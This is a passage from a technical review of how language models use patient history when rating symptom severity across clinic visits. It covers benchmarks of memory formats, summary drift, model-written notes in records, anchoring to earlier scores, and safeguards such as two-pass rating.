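Wang, Zhao and Zhao (2026), in *ClinTraceBench*, compared eight ways of giving a model a patient's history. They started with real hospital records of people with diabetes, high blood pressure, chronic kidney disease or coronary artery disease. A language model turned each patient's dates, laboratory results, diagnoses and treatments into an invented doctor-patient conversation covering all their visits. The 385 conversations that passed automatic checks covered a median of 10 visits and a maximum of 93. The data contain no psychiatric severity ratings.

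Four models, all weaker than today's best, answered 6,271 questions about these patients. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, from the worst model to the best.

| History in the prompt | All questions | One laboratory value | Treatment given | Trend across visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8–33 | 0–1 | 1–26 | 0–33 |
| Last visit only | 42–47 | 12–16 | 14–37 | 18–35 |
| Full conversation | 63–71 | 78–84 | 87–97 | 26–47 |
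| Five visits retrieved to match the question | 60–70 | 74–80 | 86–94 | 27–43 |
| Table of events, visit by visit | 58–60 | 89–92 | 51–69 | 21–41 |
| One short summary | 46–50 | 35–36 | 35–51 | 26–34 |
| Extracted facts (Mem0) | 52–56 | 49–52 | 54–73 | 30–39 |
| Short linked notes (A-Mem) | 51–55 | 42–49 | 44–65 | 32–38 |

The full conversation gave the best overall result for every model, and retrieval came within one to four points of it. The summary, limited to 500 tokens (a little under 400 words), was only slightly better overall than the last visit alone. When Wang and colleagues doubled that limit for 20 of the patients, overall accuracy fell for three of the four models.

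For single laboratory values, the table of events worked better than even the full conversation, probably because a number is easier to find in an orderly list. A dated list of severity scores might have the same advantage. But the table did much worse on treatments, and so did the summary, which scored 35 to 51 percent on questions with four possible answers. This would matter for severity ratings because an old score should get less weight after a change of treatment, and a model can't reduce that weight if the summary leaves out the new drug.

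The models scored poorly on questions about trends, whichever kind of history they were given. These questions asked whether a laboratory value had risen, fallen or stayed the same over two to five visits, and by how much. GPT-4o mini scored higher with no record (33 percent) than with the full conversation (26 percent). The four models averaged 36 percent with the full conversation and 30 percent with only the last visit, although a single visit seldom shows a trend.

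Wang and colleagues attribute poor results on trends to shortening, which discards the values for individual visits. Their figures support this only weakly, because the two memory systems averaged 34 and 35 percent, almost the same as with the full conversation. Most of the difficulty seems to come from comparing visits, even when the prompt contains every value.

Another 134 questions asked how a laboratory value had changed after a treatment. Given the full conversation, Claude Sonnet 4.6 correctly identified 69 to 94 percent of medium and large changes, depending on the type, but almost no small rises or falls. Each type had few questions, so these percentages are rough.

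A longer history also made the models more likely to answer when they should not have. For 1,500 questions about facts the conversation never mentioned, the correct reply was that the information was insufficient. The models gave that reply 88 to 99 percent of the time when they saw only the last visit, and 70 to 91 percent when they saw the full conversation. Part of the gap came from strict scoring of wordy replies, but with more lenient scoring the averages were still 93 and 84 percent. About half of the real errors were invented values. If nobody asked the young man about hallucinations in September, a model that sees a long history has more material for a plausible guess.

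### Lost links and outdated summaries

A summary can keep two facts and lose the connection between them. To test this, Wang and colleagues added sentences for 20 of the patients in which a doctor linked a finding to a diagnosis, for example an abnormal kidney test to kidney disease. They added each sentence before a model built the summary or memory, so that model could read it. They then asked the four answering models whether the doctor had made the link.

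Of the 19 added links, no model recovered more than one (5.3 percent) with Mem0 or A-Mem, or any with the summary. Letting each answering model build its own memory made no difference. The shortened histories usually kept the laboratory result but not the doctor's interpretation of it. Nineteen cases are few, but if the true recovery rate were 30 percent, a result this poor would occur only about 1 percent of the time.

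For severity ratings, the equivalent link is between a patient's words and a score. In the BPRS study of at-risk patients, the best prompt included the earlier transcript with its score, and it did better than a prompt with the score alone. A summary such as "hears voices, sleeps badly, BPRS total 50" keeps the score but doesn't show which statements led the rater to which item ratings. It may therefore be less useful than the transcript and score together, although nobody has tested this with severity ratings.

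Wang and colleagues also added such sentences after the shortened histories had been built. The shortened histories didn't contain the additions, so models using them answered "no" almost every time and scored about 50 percent on a balanced set of questions. With the full conversation, they scored 87 to 94 percent. This result shows what happens when a clinic corrects a record but keeps using the old summary, and doesn't measure how well a model summarises.

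Even software that updates its stored facts can get the update wrong. *HaluMem* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2025) tested memory systems on long invented conversations between users and an assistant. The systems accumulated errors while extracting and updating facts, and these errors led to wrong answers. In one example, the assistant recalls that a user's health has improved to "Good", the user replies that it has since worsened to "Poor", and the system stores "Good". A rating model that later read this entry would start from a health status that the patient had explicitly corrected.

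Outdated diagnoses can survive in summaries of real records too. In *Large Language Models with Temporal Reasoning for Longitudinal Clinical Summarization and Prediction*, Kruse, Hu and colleagues (2025) used small open models to write discharge summaries for intensive-care patients. An emergency physician reviewed ten pairs of summaries, with one summary in each pair written directly from the record and the other written using retrieval. Retrieval led to somewhat fewer invented statements, but both methods often kept diagnoses that were out of date or that doctors had ruled out.

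### Summaries that a model keeps revising

After each visit, a clinic can have a model write a new summary from the whole record or revise the existing summary. Revising takes less computation, but each revision starts from text that has already lost some information. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches on puzzles and simulated tasks, and used no clinical data.

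In the study's clearest test, GPT-5.4 wrote down lessons from the correct solutions to 19 visual puzzles that it had already solved without help, then tried the same puzzles again with the lessons in the prompt. It still solved every puzzle when it had written the lessons from all 19 solutions at once, but it solved only 52.6 percent by the tenth round when it had revised them after each puzzle.

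Some of that drop could be luck, because the researchers picked puzzles that the model happened to solve the first time. But the effect persisted in a larger test that averaged ten runs on 33 puzzles. GPT-5.4 solved 58.5 percent without lessons and 38.5 percent with lessons that it had revised for ten rounds.

Zhang and colleagues found the same rise and fall in agents that managed their own notes. With GPT-5.5, accuracy was 78 percent without notes, peaked at 80 and fell to 68 after 400 steps. They suggest that small errors build up because the model writes each new version of its notes from the previous one, including any mistakes. In several of their tests, keeping the original records in the prompt worked about as well as using the lessons distilled from them.

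Lessons for solving puzzles differ from facts about a patient, so these figures don't predict how fast a clinical summary would deteriorate. The number of revisions probably also matters. *Evaluating Memory Structure in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that models rarely invented memories in normal use but did so more often over hundreds of consecutive updates. A clinic that sees the young man twice a year would never make that many updates, but a hospital that revised a summary after every nursing note could.

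### Model-written notes in hospital records

Once a clinician files a model-written note, it becomes part of the record that later models read. Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci (2026) studied this in *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop*, using real intensive-care records from 300 hospital admissions. The records predate model-written notes, so the researchers could control how much model-written text was in them. A model read the records and wrote the part of the discharge summary that describes the hospital stay, and the researchers compared its version with the doctor's.

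In the first experiment, the researchers added redundant notes until these made up 5 to 50 percent of the record. Qwen3.8-27B wrote some of them as summaries of the preceding notes. Others matched the summaries in length and position but contained either standard template phrases or text copied from earlier human notes.

Only the model-written summaries clearly made the later text worse. Another model rated the accuracy of the main reading model's output on a scale from 1 to 5. When added text made up half of the record, the rating was 0.47 points lower with model-written summaries than with copied snippets. The effect was modest, about half the usual variation between repeated runs, but it was consistent. When added text made up a quarter of the record, all seven reading models' output overlapped less with the doctor's wording if the additions were summaries instead of copies.

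Liu and colleagues had Qwen rewrite the copied notes in its own words to test whether the model's style caused the harm. This made almost no difference, so the harm came from the summaries' content. With summaries in a quarter of the record, the reading model's text contained about four more claims than with copied notes, and the share of claims that the doctor's version supported fell by 3.7 percentage points. The share that contradicted the doctor's version barely changed, so most of the extra claims were things the doctor had not mentioned, and many may have been true. The prompt for the added summaries set a length and encouraged more supporting detail, so shorter, more selective summaries might do less harm.

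Extra detail about old symptoms could matter more in a severity rating than in a discharge summary. Li and colleagues found that including earlier sessions made estimated improvements smaller in the synthetic counselling courses. Repeated summaries would put the same old complaints into the prompt several times.

In the second experiment, Qwen rewrote one passage of a real note and introduced an error, a diagnosis that was worded as a possibility and appeared nowhere else in the record. A control record contained the same rewritten passage without the diagnosis. Liu and colleagues counted how often the diagnosis appeared in the reading model's text with the altered record but not with the control.

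This happened in 24.6 percent of cases for diagnoses that often accompany the patient's main illness, and in 16.1 percent for diagnoses that rarely do. The difference between the two figures could be due to chance. The later text almost always still described the diagnosis as possible, and no reading model presented it as confirmed in more than 0.6 percent of cases.

Five other reading models repeated the related diagnoses in 6 to 31 percent of cases and the unrelated ones in 3 to 24 percent. The two models that summarised the original records most accurately repeated the added diagnoses most often, perhaps because they picked up more detail. Using a stronger model may therefore not reduce this risk. In tests with a second model's edits, longer additions also seemed to reappear more often, in about 14 percent of cases for additions of 7 to 12 words and 7 percent for shorter ones. The added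 diagnoses hardly changed scores on general measures of text quality.

The prompt had told the reading models to keep whatever degree of certainty the notes expressed, so a model that repeated "possible pneumonia" was following its instructions. The mistake was already in the record. It could still have consequences. A clinician reviewed 24 pairs of summaries and judged 14 of the added diagnoses to be truly unsupported. Seven of those 14 had reappeared, and the clinician thought that five of the seven would probably lead to unnecessary tests or a change in care. (Half is not an estimate of how often this happens, because the researchers chose the pairs so that half showed a repeated diagnosis.)

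A severity score doesn't have even a word like "possible" to mark it as uncertain. If a model was unsure whether the young man's March interview deserved 40 or 60 and settled on 50, the September prompt contains only the 50.

### Copied text in human-written records

Clinicians were filling records with repeated text long before language models. Steinkamp, Kantrowitz and Airan-Javia (2022), in *Prevalence and Sources of Duplicate Information in the Electronic Medical Record*, analysed all 104 million notes that a Pennsylvania health system produced over six years. They counted a word as duplicated if it belonged to a run of at least ten words that had already appeared in the same patient's record. Duplicated text made up 50.1 percent of the total, and its share rose from 33.0 percent in 2015 to 54.2 percent in 2020. Nearly half of it came from a different author. The true share is probably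 higher because the method misses paraphrases.

A true statement can become false when it is copied into a later note, because the patient may have changed since it was written. Grattan, Florig and colleagues (2026), in *The Growing Use of Copy-Paste and Its Impact on Creation and Propagation*, checked the copied text in 173 notes by junior doctors in an intensive-care unit against laboratory results, drug records and other primary sources from the preceding 24 hours. They found 521 errors in total, with at least one in 149 of the notes (86 percent).

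Most of these errors were omissions, such as a note that did not mention an antibiotic the patient was receiving. Only 58 (11 percent) were outdated statements. One note said that a patient's oxygen measurement had improved and the team was stopping a heart drug, but the measurement had since fallen and the team had restarted the drug. Outdated statements were the only kind of error that became more common as the share of copied text rose, and the correlation was weak (0.22). Grattan and colleagues reviewed only copied text, so it is unclear whether freshly typed text contains fewer errors.

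These findings seem to conflict with the experiment by Liu and colleagues, in which copied text did little harm. Koo (2026) found a similar result to theirs in *Towards Robust and Fair Next Visit Diagnosis Prediction under Noisy Clinical Notes*, after asking two models to predict the diagnoses at a patient's next hospital visit from real discharge summaries. Inserting a copy of an earlier summary into a later one changed the share of diagnoses the models found by only about 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points.

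The conflict may come from differences between the tasks. Old statements are still useful for describing a whole hospital stay, which should include the first day, and for predicting the next visit's diagnoses, because a chronic illness is a good guide to them. A severity rating covers a short recent period, so a copied sentence about last month's symptoms can be wrong for that period. *From Sentiment to Signal* makes a similar point about automated measures of tone in clinical notes, where a score computed from copied text reflects an earlier day but is presented as current. The closest evidence on severity itself, from the 77 depression notes in the first section, was inconclusive.

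Copying in the human notes can also inflate a model's score. Kruse and colleagues had Llama 3 write the assessment and plan for one day of a real intensive-care stay, and scored the result by its overlap with the doctor's wording. The score was 16.6 without earlier notes, 33.2 with the previous day's note and 32.4 with all earlier notes. If the doctor had copied much of the previous day's plan, a model that did the same would score well without using any information about the new day. The comparison did not include a carry-forward baseline, which here would be the previous day's plan copied unchanged.

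Tools that draft notes from a recorded conversation may reduce copying. *The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload* found less copied text in emergency notes that doctors wrote with such a tool. The study did not check the notes for accuracy or completeness, so it does not show whether the tool reduced errors or replaced one kind with another.

### When the earlier score is the model's own

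Suppose the clinic stops using human raters after March. The model's September rating then becomes the earlier score for the following March, and so on. If the model gives its last rating a fixed weight w, each new rating is

new rating = w × last model rating + (1 − w) × current reading

The results below are calculated from this formula, not measured in an experiment. They use the weight of 0.57 from the earlier worked example, where it minimised the average error when the earlier score came from a human.

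Suppose the young man's true level stays at 50, but the model misreads one interview and rates him 60. Even if it reads every later interview correctly, its next three ratings are 55.7, 53.2 and 51.9. With visits every six months, his rating is still 1.9 points too high a year and a half after the error. The clinic would also see his scores fall across four visits, which would look like a slow recovery even though he hasn't changed.

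The table shows how much of a 10-point error remains with different weights.

| Weight on last rating | Next visit | Second visit | Third visit | Fourth visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 3.0 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| 0.57 | 5.7 | 3.2 | 1.9 | 1.1 |
| 0.80 | 8.0 | 6.4 | 5.1 | 4.1 |

If a patient's true level moves by 10 points and stays there, a model with a weight of 0.57 reports a change of about 4.3 points at the first visit afterwards, 6.8 at the second and 8.1 at the third. A relapse that lasted only one visit would never appear as more than 4.3 points.

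A constant bias does not fade. In the BPRS study, predicted totals from open English interviews averaged about 10 points too low. Suppose the current reading always has this bias, and a human rated the patient correctly in March. The September rating is then 4.3 points too low, the next 6.8 and the one after that 8.1, with the error approaching the full 10 points over later visits. A patient whose symptoms never changed would seem to improve at each visit. If a human had correctly rated each preceding visit, the error would have stayed at 4.3 points. The earlier scores in the BPRS study all came from people, so the gain in accuracy it found doesn't carry over to a chain of model ratings.

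If the model's reading errors are independent from visit to visit, giving the previous rating a weight of 0.57 eventually cuts the random error for a stable patient roughly in half, from about 6.9 points to 3.6 under the worked example's assumptions. But a model that misinterprets how the young man talks about his voices will probably do so again at the next visit. These repeated errors don't cancel, so the ratings would look consistent even though they were wrong.

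A March score from the model should also get less weight than one from a trained rater. In the worked example, the error variance was 16 for the human score and 48 for the model's reading. If the March score came from a model reading with an error variance of 48, its justified weight in September would be 0.41 instead of 0.57, again assuming independent errors. A score alone in the prompt doesn't show who gave it, which is one reason to keep model scores separate from human ones.

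Real models don't apply a fixed weight. The anchoring experiments measured weights of around 0.3, and at that weight most of an error would be gone after two visits. Those experiments covered a single step, and Liu and colleagues leave the effect of repeated rounds of model-written notes to future work.

Listing several old ratings in the prompt can make the problem worse, because the later ones are already partly based on the earlier ones. Suppose that at the third visit the model gives a weight of 0.3 to the March score, 0.3 to its own September rating and 0.4 to the new interview. More than half of the September rating came from the March score, so the March score has a total weight of 0.47, which is more than the new interview has, and the September interview has only 0.13.

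## Rating before seeing earlier scores, and other safeguards

A clinic can prevent the March score from influencing the September rating by having the model rate the new interview before it sees anything from March. But that rating then loses the accuracy that a good earlier score adds. People who score X-rays, fill in questionnaires or examine crime-scene evidence face the same choice, and researchers have tested some of the options.

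### X-rays in known and unknown order

In trials of drugs for rheumatoid arthritis, readers score joint damage on X-rays taken a year or more apart. They can score each film on its own, a patient's films together without knowing which is older, or the films together in known order. Van der Heijde, Boonen and colleagues (1999) showed in *Reading radiographs in chronological order, in pairs or as single films* that the choice affects how much change readers find. Two readers independently scored films of 10 patients, taken a year apart. They agreed closely on the amount of damage with all three methods (0.94 in known order, 0.88 in pairs and 0.93 for single films, where 1 is perfect). But the measured change was more reliable in known order (0.39) than in pairs (0.22) or for single films (0.24).

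In another 12 patients, who had yearly films over three years, readers recorded 15.9 points of new damage when they knew the order of the films, and 8.5 or 8.3 points when they scored each date separately. The scores given with the order known also suggested that the damage grew steadily, while those from the other methods suggested that it levelled off after the first year.

Knowing the order of the films can help because a faint mark on the newer film is more convincing as damage if the older film shows smooth bone at the same spot. But it also leads readers to expect more damage on the newer film, since joint damage usually grows. Suppose a joint has not changed but looks slightly different on two films because the patient's hand lay at a different angle. Readers who don't know the order will call the newer film worse about half the time, so these mistakes cancel out over many patients.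 Readers who know the order may accept the difference as new damage when the newer film looks worse and dismiss it when the newer film looks better, which raises the average score even if no patient has got worse.

Bruynesteyn, van der Heijde and colleagues (2002), in *Detecting radiological changes in rheumatoid arthritis that are considered important*, checked the readings against an international expert panel's judgment of which patients had worsened enough to justify a change of treatment. Readers' scores detected 60 percent of these patients when the order was known and 20 percent when it was unknown. With the order known, the scores also correctly identified 88 percent of the patients who had not worsened that much. Much of the gain came from closer agreement between readers. A change had to reach 13.8 points to be distinguishable from reader disagreement when the order was unknown,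 compared with 5.0 points when it was known. However, readers who share an expectation will also agree more, and the panel may have known the order too.

A longer study found a much smaller effect. In *Chronological reading of radiographs in rheumatoid arthritis increases efficiency*, two readers scored films of 62 patients over 11 years. Measured damage grew by an average of 3.8 points a year, and knowing the order of the films added 0.4 points a year compared with reading them in random order. Knowing the order also lowered the standard error of the yearly rate from 0.35 to 0.30, so a trial would need about 27 percent fewer patients. The researchers conclude that knowing the order doesn't cause bias. The extra 0.4 points could be damage that readers otherwise miss, but it could also come from readers expecting damage to grow.

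An earlier X-ray doesn't help with every diagnosis. In *Diagnostic Utility of Serial Radiography in Foot Osteomyelitis in People With Diabetes*, readers who had two X-rays from different dates detected bone infection about as well as readers who had only the later one.

History made measured changes larger for the X-rays but smaller in the synthetic counselling courses. One likely reason is that X-ray readers compare two films to find a difference, while the counselling methods estimated a current level from a text still full of old complaints. Another is that joint damage mostly worsens, so readers may expect it to, whereas depression can worsen or improve. Telling a model that the young man started a new drug in April might similarly bias its ratings, in his case toward improvement.

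### Patients who see their previous answers

Patients can also look back at their earlier answers when they repeat a questionnaire. Guyatt, Berman and colleagues (1985), in *Should study subjects see their previous responses?*, tested this with 43 people with stable heart or lung disease at three visits, two weeks apart. Their scores for breathlessness, fatigue and emotional state varied much less when they could see their previous answers.

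Less variation is desirable in patients who haven't changed, but patients who copied their old answers would produce it too. The researchers therefore also tested 13 people with lung disease before and after doctors improved their treatment. These patients reported similarly large improvements whether or not they could see their old answers. With only 13 patients, however, the researchers could easily have missed a moderate reduction in the reported change.

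Stronger evidence against copying comes from a randomised trial of drugs that open the airways. Guyatt, Townsend and colleagues (1989), in *Should study subjects see their previous responses: Data from a randomized control trial*, found that the questionnaire detected the drugs' effects about equally well whether or not patients could see their old answers. But when they could, changes in breathlessness and fatigue correlated more strongly with changes in lung function and in the distance they could walk in six minutes. Shrinking every change by the same fraction would not change these correlations, so the increase suggests that the answers contained less noise.

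The benefit may disappear over longer gaps. Schünemann, Guyatt and colleagues (2002), in *A Randomized Controlled Trial to Evaluate the Effect of Informing Patients*, randomly assigned 85 patients to see or not see the answers they had given three months earlier, before a rehabilitation programme. Seeing the answers made little difference, perhaps because the patients could no longer remember the state those answers described.

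These patients had an advantage over any rater because they could compare their earlier answers, such as "some" breathlessness two weeks before, with how they now felt. A model has only the transcript, so if the young man doesn't mention his sleep in September, it has nothing to compare with his March answer.

### Recording a judgement before seeing the context

Forensic scientists have developed a compromise in which examiners still see the biasing information, but late. In an early study described in *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, fingerprint examiners changed 17 percent of their earlier judgements of the same prints after hearing that the suspect had confessed or had an alibi.

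Krane, Ford and colleagues (2008) proposed the compromise for DNA laboratories in *Sequential Unmasking*. An analyst first interprets the crime-scene sample without seeing any known person's DNA profile, and writes down the genetic variants in it, the likely number of contributors, and which variants would include or exclude a person. A case manager then reveals the known profiles in steps, starting with people whose DNA is expected to be there, such as the victim. Suspects' profiles come last, after the analyst has calculated how many people in the population would match by chance.

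Jeffrey Wells, a biologist, objected that nobody knew how often such bias occurred in DNA work, so nobody would know whether the procedure had helped. Krane and colleagues replied that it would be foolish to assume that DNA analysts were immune to an effect seen in many other fields. Another commentator, Brent Ostrum, then checked the studies they had cited. Several had tested only students, and one with 180 mental health experts had found no significant bias. *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions* cites a later systematic review that counted 29 studies, in 14 forensic disciplines, showing an influence of confirmation bias.

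The original procedure lets analysts revise their first interpretation freely as long as they document the changes. Dror, Thompson and colleagues (2015), in *Context Management Toolbox*, argue that documentation only makes bias easier to see. They suggest that examiners also record how confident they are before they see the known samples. Changing a tentative judgement is then easy to justify, but a laboratory could forbid changes to a confident one or require a second examiner to review them blind.

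Dror and colleagues also distinguish irrelevant information, which examiners should never see, from relevant but biasing information, which they should see as late as possible. A suspect's confession is irrelevant to reading a fingerprint. The young man's March score is more like the suspect's DNA profile, because it is relevant to his September rating but could bias it. *Biased and Biasing* (2025) recommends the same order, starting with the evidence itself and whatever is most relevant and least biasing.

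Withholding information until after a first judgement protects that judgement, but not necessarily the final one. In *Bias is persistent*, Oberlader and Verschuere (2025) gave 308 people, mostly without experience of risk assessment, an invented case of a man convicted of rape. The participants filled in a short standard scale for the risk of reoffending and learned that the correct result was below average. They then decided how closely their own final assessment would follow that result. One group never saw irrelevant details about the man, another saw them from the start, and a third saw them only after completing the scale.

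The irrelevant details led people to depart further from the scale's result, and delaying those details didn't help. The data were 6.5 times more likely if the delay had no benefit than if it had the predicted one. Trained examiners might do better, and the study tested only the order of information, without confidence ratings or limits on revision. Still, the result is a good reason to keep the first judgement instead of overwriting it.

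### A two-pass procedure for models

A clinic could apply the same idea to a language model by using two separate requests. Separation is easier to guarantee with a model than with a person, because a model given only the September interview has no access to the March interview or scores unless the software adds stored memories or the interview notes contain text copied from earlier records.

| | First request | Second request |
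|---|---|---|
| Interviews | September | September and March |
| Scores | None | First-pass ratings, and the March score with its date and rater |
| Other material | Scale manual and rating period | The same, plus changes in treatment |
| Output for each item | Rating, supporting quotation, confidence | Rating, and the evidence for any change |

In the second request, the model must cite evidence for each change. The March transcript might show that "the noise" is the young man's name for his voices, which would justify raising a hallucination rating that was too low because the model had misunderstood the phrase. But if he clearly said in September that the voices had stopped, his March score of 4 is no reason to raise the rating from 1.

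Software can check that each quotation appears in the transcript, but not that it was the reason for the change. In the peer-review experiment, models that adopted a supplied score usually rewrote their reviews to fit it. Following Dror and colleagues, a clinic could send a change to a human if the first rating was confident and was supported by a clear quotation. The clinic would first need to test whether a model's stated confidence is reliable, because the models in the triage study grew more confident in wrong levels as they read on.

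The clinic should store both ratings. The second uses more information and may be the better estimate of how ill the young man is now, but differences between first-pass ratings are better for judging change, since the March score cannot shrink them. Those differences are noisy, though. If the reading error is 6.9 points, as in the worked example, and errors are independent, a change between two first-pass ratings must exceed about 19 points to count as reliable, compared with 11 for two human ratings.

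The first-pass rating is also the safer one to pass on to the next visit. Because it depends only on its own interview, it cannot carry forward an earlier mistake or cause the March score to be counted twice in next year's rating.

This procedure is a proposal, and no published study appears to have tested it on severity ratings. In a mildly encouraging related result, Ji and colleagues had GPT-5.4 compare two periods of students' phone data before it saw the earlier questionnaire score, and it classified changes in depression better than with a single prompt. Other results are less encouraging. When Zeng and Zhang only told a model to form its own estimate first, with the old estimate already in the prompt, the old estimate influenced its answer almost as much. GPT-4o, after committing to an answer, still abandoned 97 percent of its correct diagnoses when a clinician argued against them.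 A model could therefore rate the interview well in the first pass and still shift its rating toward the March score in the second.

Accuracy may also fall, because the best prompt in the BPRS study included both transcripts and the old score together. It is unknown whether a second pass would do as well. A fair test would compare a single request without history, a single request with everything, and the two-pass procedure, and would use reference raters who had not seen the earlier scores.

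A simpler version replaces the second request with the fixed-weight formula. The clinic then knows the weight and can undo the weighting later, but the formula can't give March less weight when the September interview is unusually clear.

### EmoTrack and the learned gate

Researchers can train a model to set how much history to use, instead of choosing a weight themselves or leaving the choice to a prompt. EmoTrack, by Wu and colleagues, does this for PHQ-8 scores. It is a small network with about a million parameters, and it works from text that two larger language models have already processed. One scores the same 23 features that AIDA uses, and the other converts each of the client's turns into a list of numbers that represents its meaning.

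EmoTrack builds a separate internal representation for each of the eight symptoms. If there is a previous session, it compresses the client's turns from that session into a few summaries, and each symptom's representation retrieves what is relevant to it. The network then updates the representation:

new representation = current representation + gate × retrieved history

The network calculates the gate from the current representation and the retrieved history. The gate is a set of values ranging from 0, where the history has no effect, to 1, where it has its full effect. It can therefore let in old remarks about sleep while blocking old remarks about appetite. A second gate controls an average of the whole previous session in the same way. EmoTrack never receives earlier scores.

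During training, Wu and colleagues also removed the previous session at random, in 10 percent of cases for the large Qwen dataset and 20 percent for the small GPT-5.4-mini dataset. This should stop the network from depending on history that may be missing or out of date. Random removal lowered the average error from 2.68 to 2.62 points in the large dataset, but in the small one the error was lowest when the previous session was never removed.

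All the tests of memory used synthetic counselling sessions. The table gives the average error of single ratings with different amounts of history.

| History available to EmoTrack | Qwen courses | GPT-5.4-mini courses |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.71 | 3.86 |
| Previous session | 2.62 | 3.84 |
| Previous two sessions | 2.59 | 3.76 |
| All earlier sessions | 2.61 | 3.79 |

The gains are small. For the GPT-5.4-mini courses, adding the previous session changed the error by 0.02 points, while repeated training runs of the same network differed by about 0.1.

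The averages also combine opposite effects. When a client's severity had not changed since the previous session, memory reduced the error by 9.2 percent in the Qwen courses and 5.9 percent in the GPT-5.4-mini courses. After a change of five points or more, memory increased the error by 2.2 and 3.4 percent, respectively. The gate evidently didn't close far enough when clients had changed abruptly.

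Even so, the harm was modest. On worsening courses, EmoTrack's error was 3.45 points, compared with 3.13 for the best method that read only the current session. Giving AIDA all the earlier transcripts raised its error by about 11 percent for clients whose courses improved, although that comparison groups clients by whole courses rather than single changes. Wu and colleagues did not test EmoTrack's memory without the gate, so it is unclear whether the gate limited the harm. They also report only the error of single ratings, which leaves open whether EmoTrack's estimated changes shrink as those of AIDA and LMIQ did.

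Training can also target a particular kind of mistake. Wu and colleagues tried an extra penalty for rating a client below the cutoff of 10 when the true score was at or above it. In the GPT-5.4-mini courses, EmoTrack then missed 42 percent of sessions at or above the cutoff, down from 71 percent. But false alarms rose from 11 to 27 percent of the other sessions, and average error rose slightly, from 3.84 to 4.04. A clinic that fears missing a relapse might accept these increases. The penalty applies to the level of severity, however, and doesn't correct an estimate of change.

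### Altering the earlier score

Whatever method a clinic uses, it can test for over-reliance by running the same case again with a different earlier score. Suppose the September interview stays the same and the clinic changes the March score in the prompt from 30 to 50. If the model's rating rises from 36 to 45, the slope is

(45 − 36) / (50 − 30) = 0.45

Whether that is too much depends on the justified weight. A slope of 0.45 would be too low for the model in the earlier worked example, where the justified weight was 0.57, but far too high for a model whose readings had an RMSE of 5, where it would be 0.20.

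Running the case without any March score gives a second check. If the model is taking a weighted average, ratings of 36 and 45 imply that it would rate the interview alone at 40.9, since 0.45 × 30 + 0.55 × 40.9 = 36. If it instead gives 38 without a score, then including a March score, whatever its value, adds about 1.6 points to the weighted average. Kapetanovic and colleagues saw a similar effect of the score block with GPT-4.1. A further run with "March score: not available" in the same layout would help separate the effect of the number from that of the surrounding text.

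The clinic should try several plausible values of the earlier score, because two cannot show whether the model's rating changes linearly with it. The typical change between visits in the BPRS study was about 7 points, and a model may be right to give little weight to a score 20 points away from what the interview suggests. Smaller differences are more realistic but need more runs for the same precision. If repeated ratings of the same prompt have a standard deviation of 3 points, five runs at each of two scores 20 points apart give the slope a standard error of 0.09. With scores 14 points apart, the standard error is 0.14.

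Including the March transcript in the prompt complicates the test because the transcript may conflict with the altered score. If the transcript describes severe symptoms and the altered score is 30, a good model should give that score less weight than it would give a genuine one. The altered item scores must also add up to the altered total. Testing the score without its transcript avoids the conflict, but a clinic that normally includes both in the prompt needs to test them together.

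The same method can test whether a model adjusts its reliance on the earlier score sensibly. The slope should fall if the prompt gives that score an older date, attributes it to a model instead of a trained rater, or mentions a new drug. If the slope stays at 0.45 in every case, the model is not using this information.

The number of patients matters more than the number of runs. Kapetanovic and colleagues calculated their uncertainty from their 20 texts instead of from the individual ratings, because thousands of ratings of the same text reveal little about how a model would rate a different one. A clinic should likewise use a few runs on many patients, including patients whose interviews clearly describe a recovery or relapse, because a high slope does most harm in those cases. It should do all of this in a test system, so that no altered score can end up in a patient's record.

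### What an evaluation should report

An evaluation of ratings with history should report the error of the carry-forward baseline for the same patients. Li and colleagues apply a stricter test in their synthetic benchmark, where a method counts as tracking change only if it beats baselines that ignore the conversation, both on changes between sessions and on whole courses. Lower error on single sessions isn't enough, because a method can achieve it by predicting typical scores. When human scores from an earlier visit are available, a straight-line prediction from the earlier score is harder to beat than carry-forward and takes almost no computation.

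An evaluation should report results separately for patients who improved, patients who worsened and patients who stayed stable, with the number of patients in each group. Without this split, EmoTrack's memory would look harmless. The evaluation should also specify in advance how large a change must be to count and how to score a prediction of exactly no change. Li and colleagues count such a prediction as a mistake whenever the true change is five points or more.

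The evaluation should report the average signed error as well as the average error, for both single items and totals, because the signed error shows whether ratings are too high or too low. On real interviews with 35 people, EmoTrack rated fatigue 0.46 points too low on average and slowed or restless movement 0.46 points too high, and these errors cancel in the total. When ratings use history, the evaluation should also split the signed errors by whether the earlier score was above or below the current reference. Errors that lean towards the old score in both groups are a sign of shrinkage.

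Studies should break down their results by the time between visits, rather than report only the average interval. If half the patients return after two weeks and half after a year, a study may find that history helps overall, although it helps only for those who return after two weeks. The breakdown should also include changes of treatment between visits.

Readers also need to know whether the earlier scores came from trained raters, from the same model or from an older one. They need to know just as much where the reference ratings came from and whether those raters had seen the earlier scores. If a model rated several visits in a row, the evaluation should report its errors for each visit, so that readers can see whether they grow from one visit to the next.

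Failed outputs can distort a comparison between prompts. Kapetanovic and colleagues needed a usable rating from each of their three prompts to form a matched set. They lost no sets with GPT-4.1 but 27 percent with Llama-3.2-3B. If a model fails more often on long histories, and the patients with long histories are the most ill, leaving out the failures makes the clinic's patients look easier to rate than they are.
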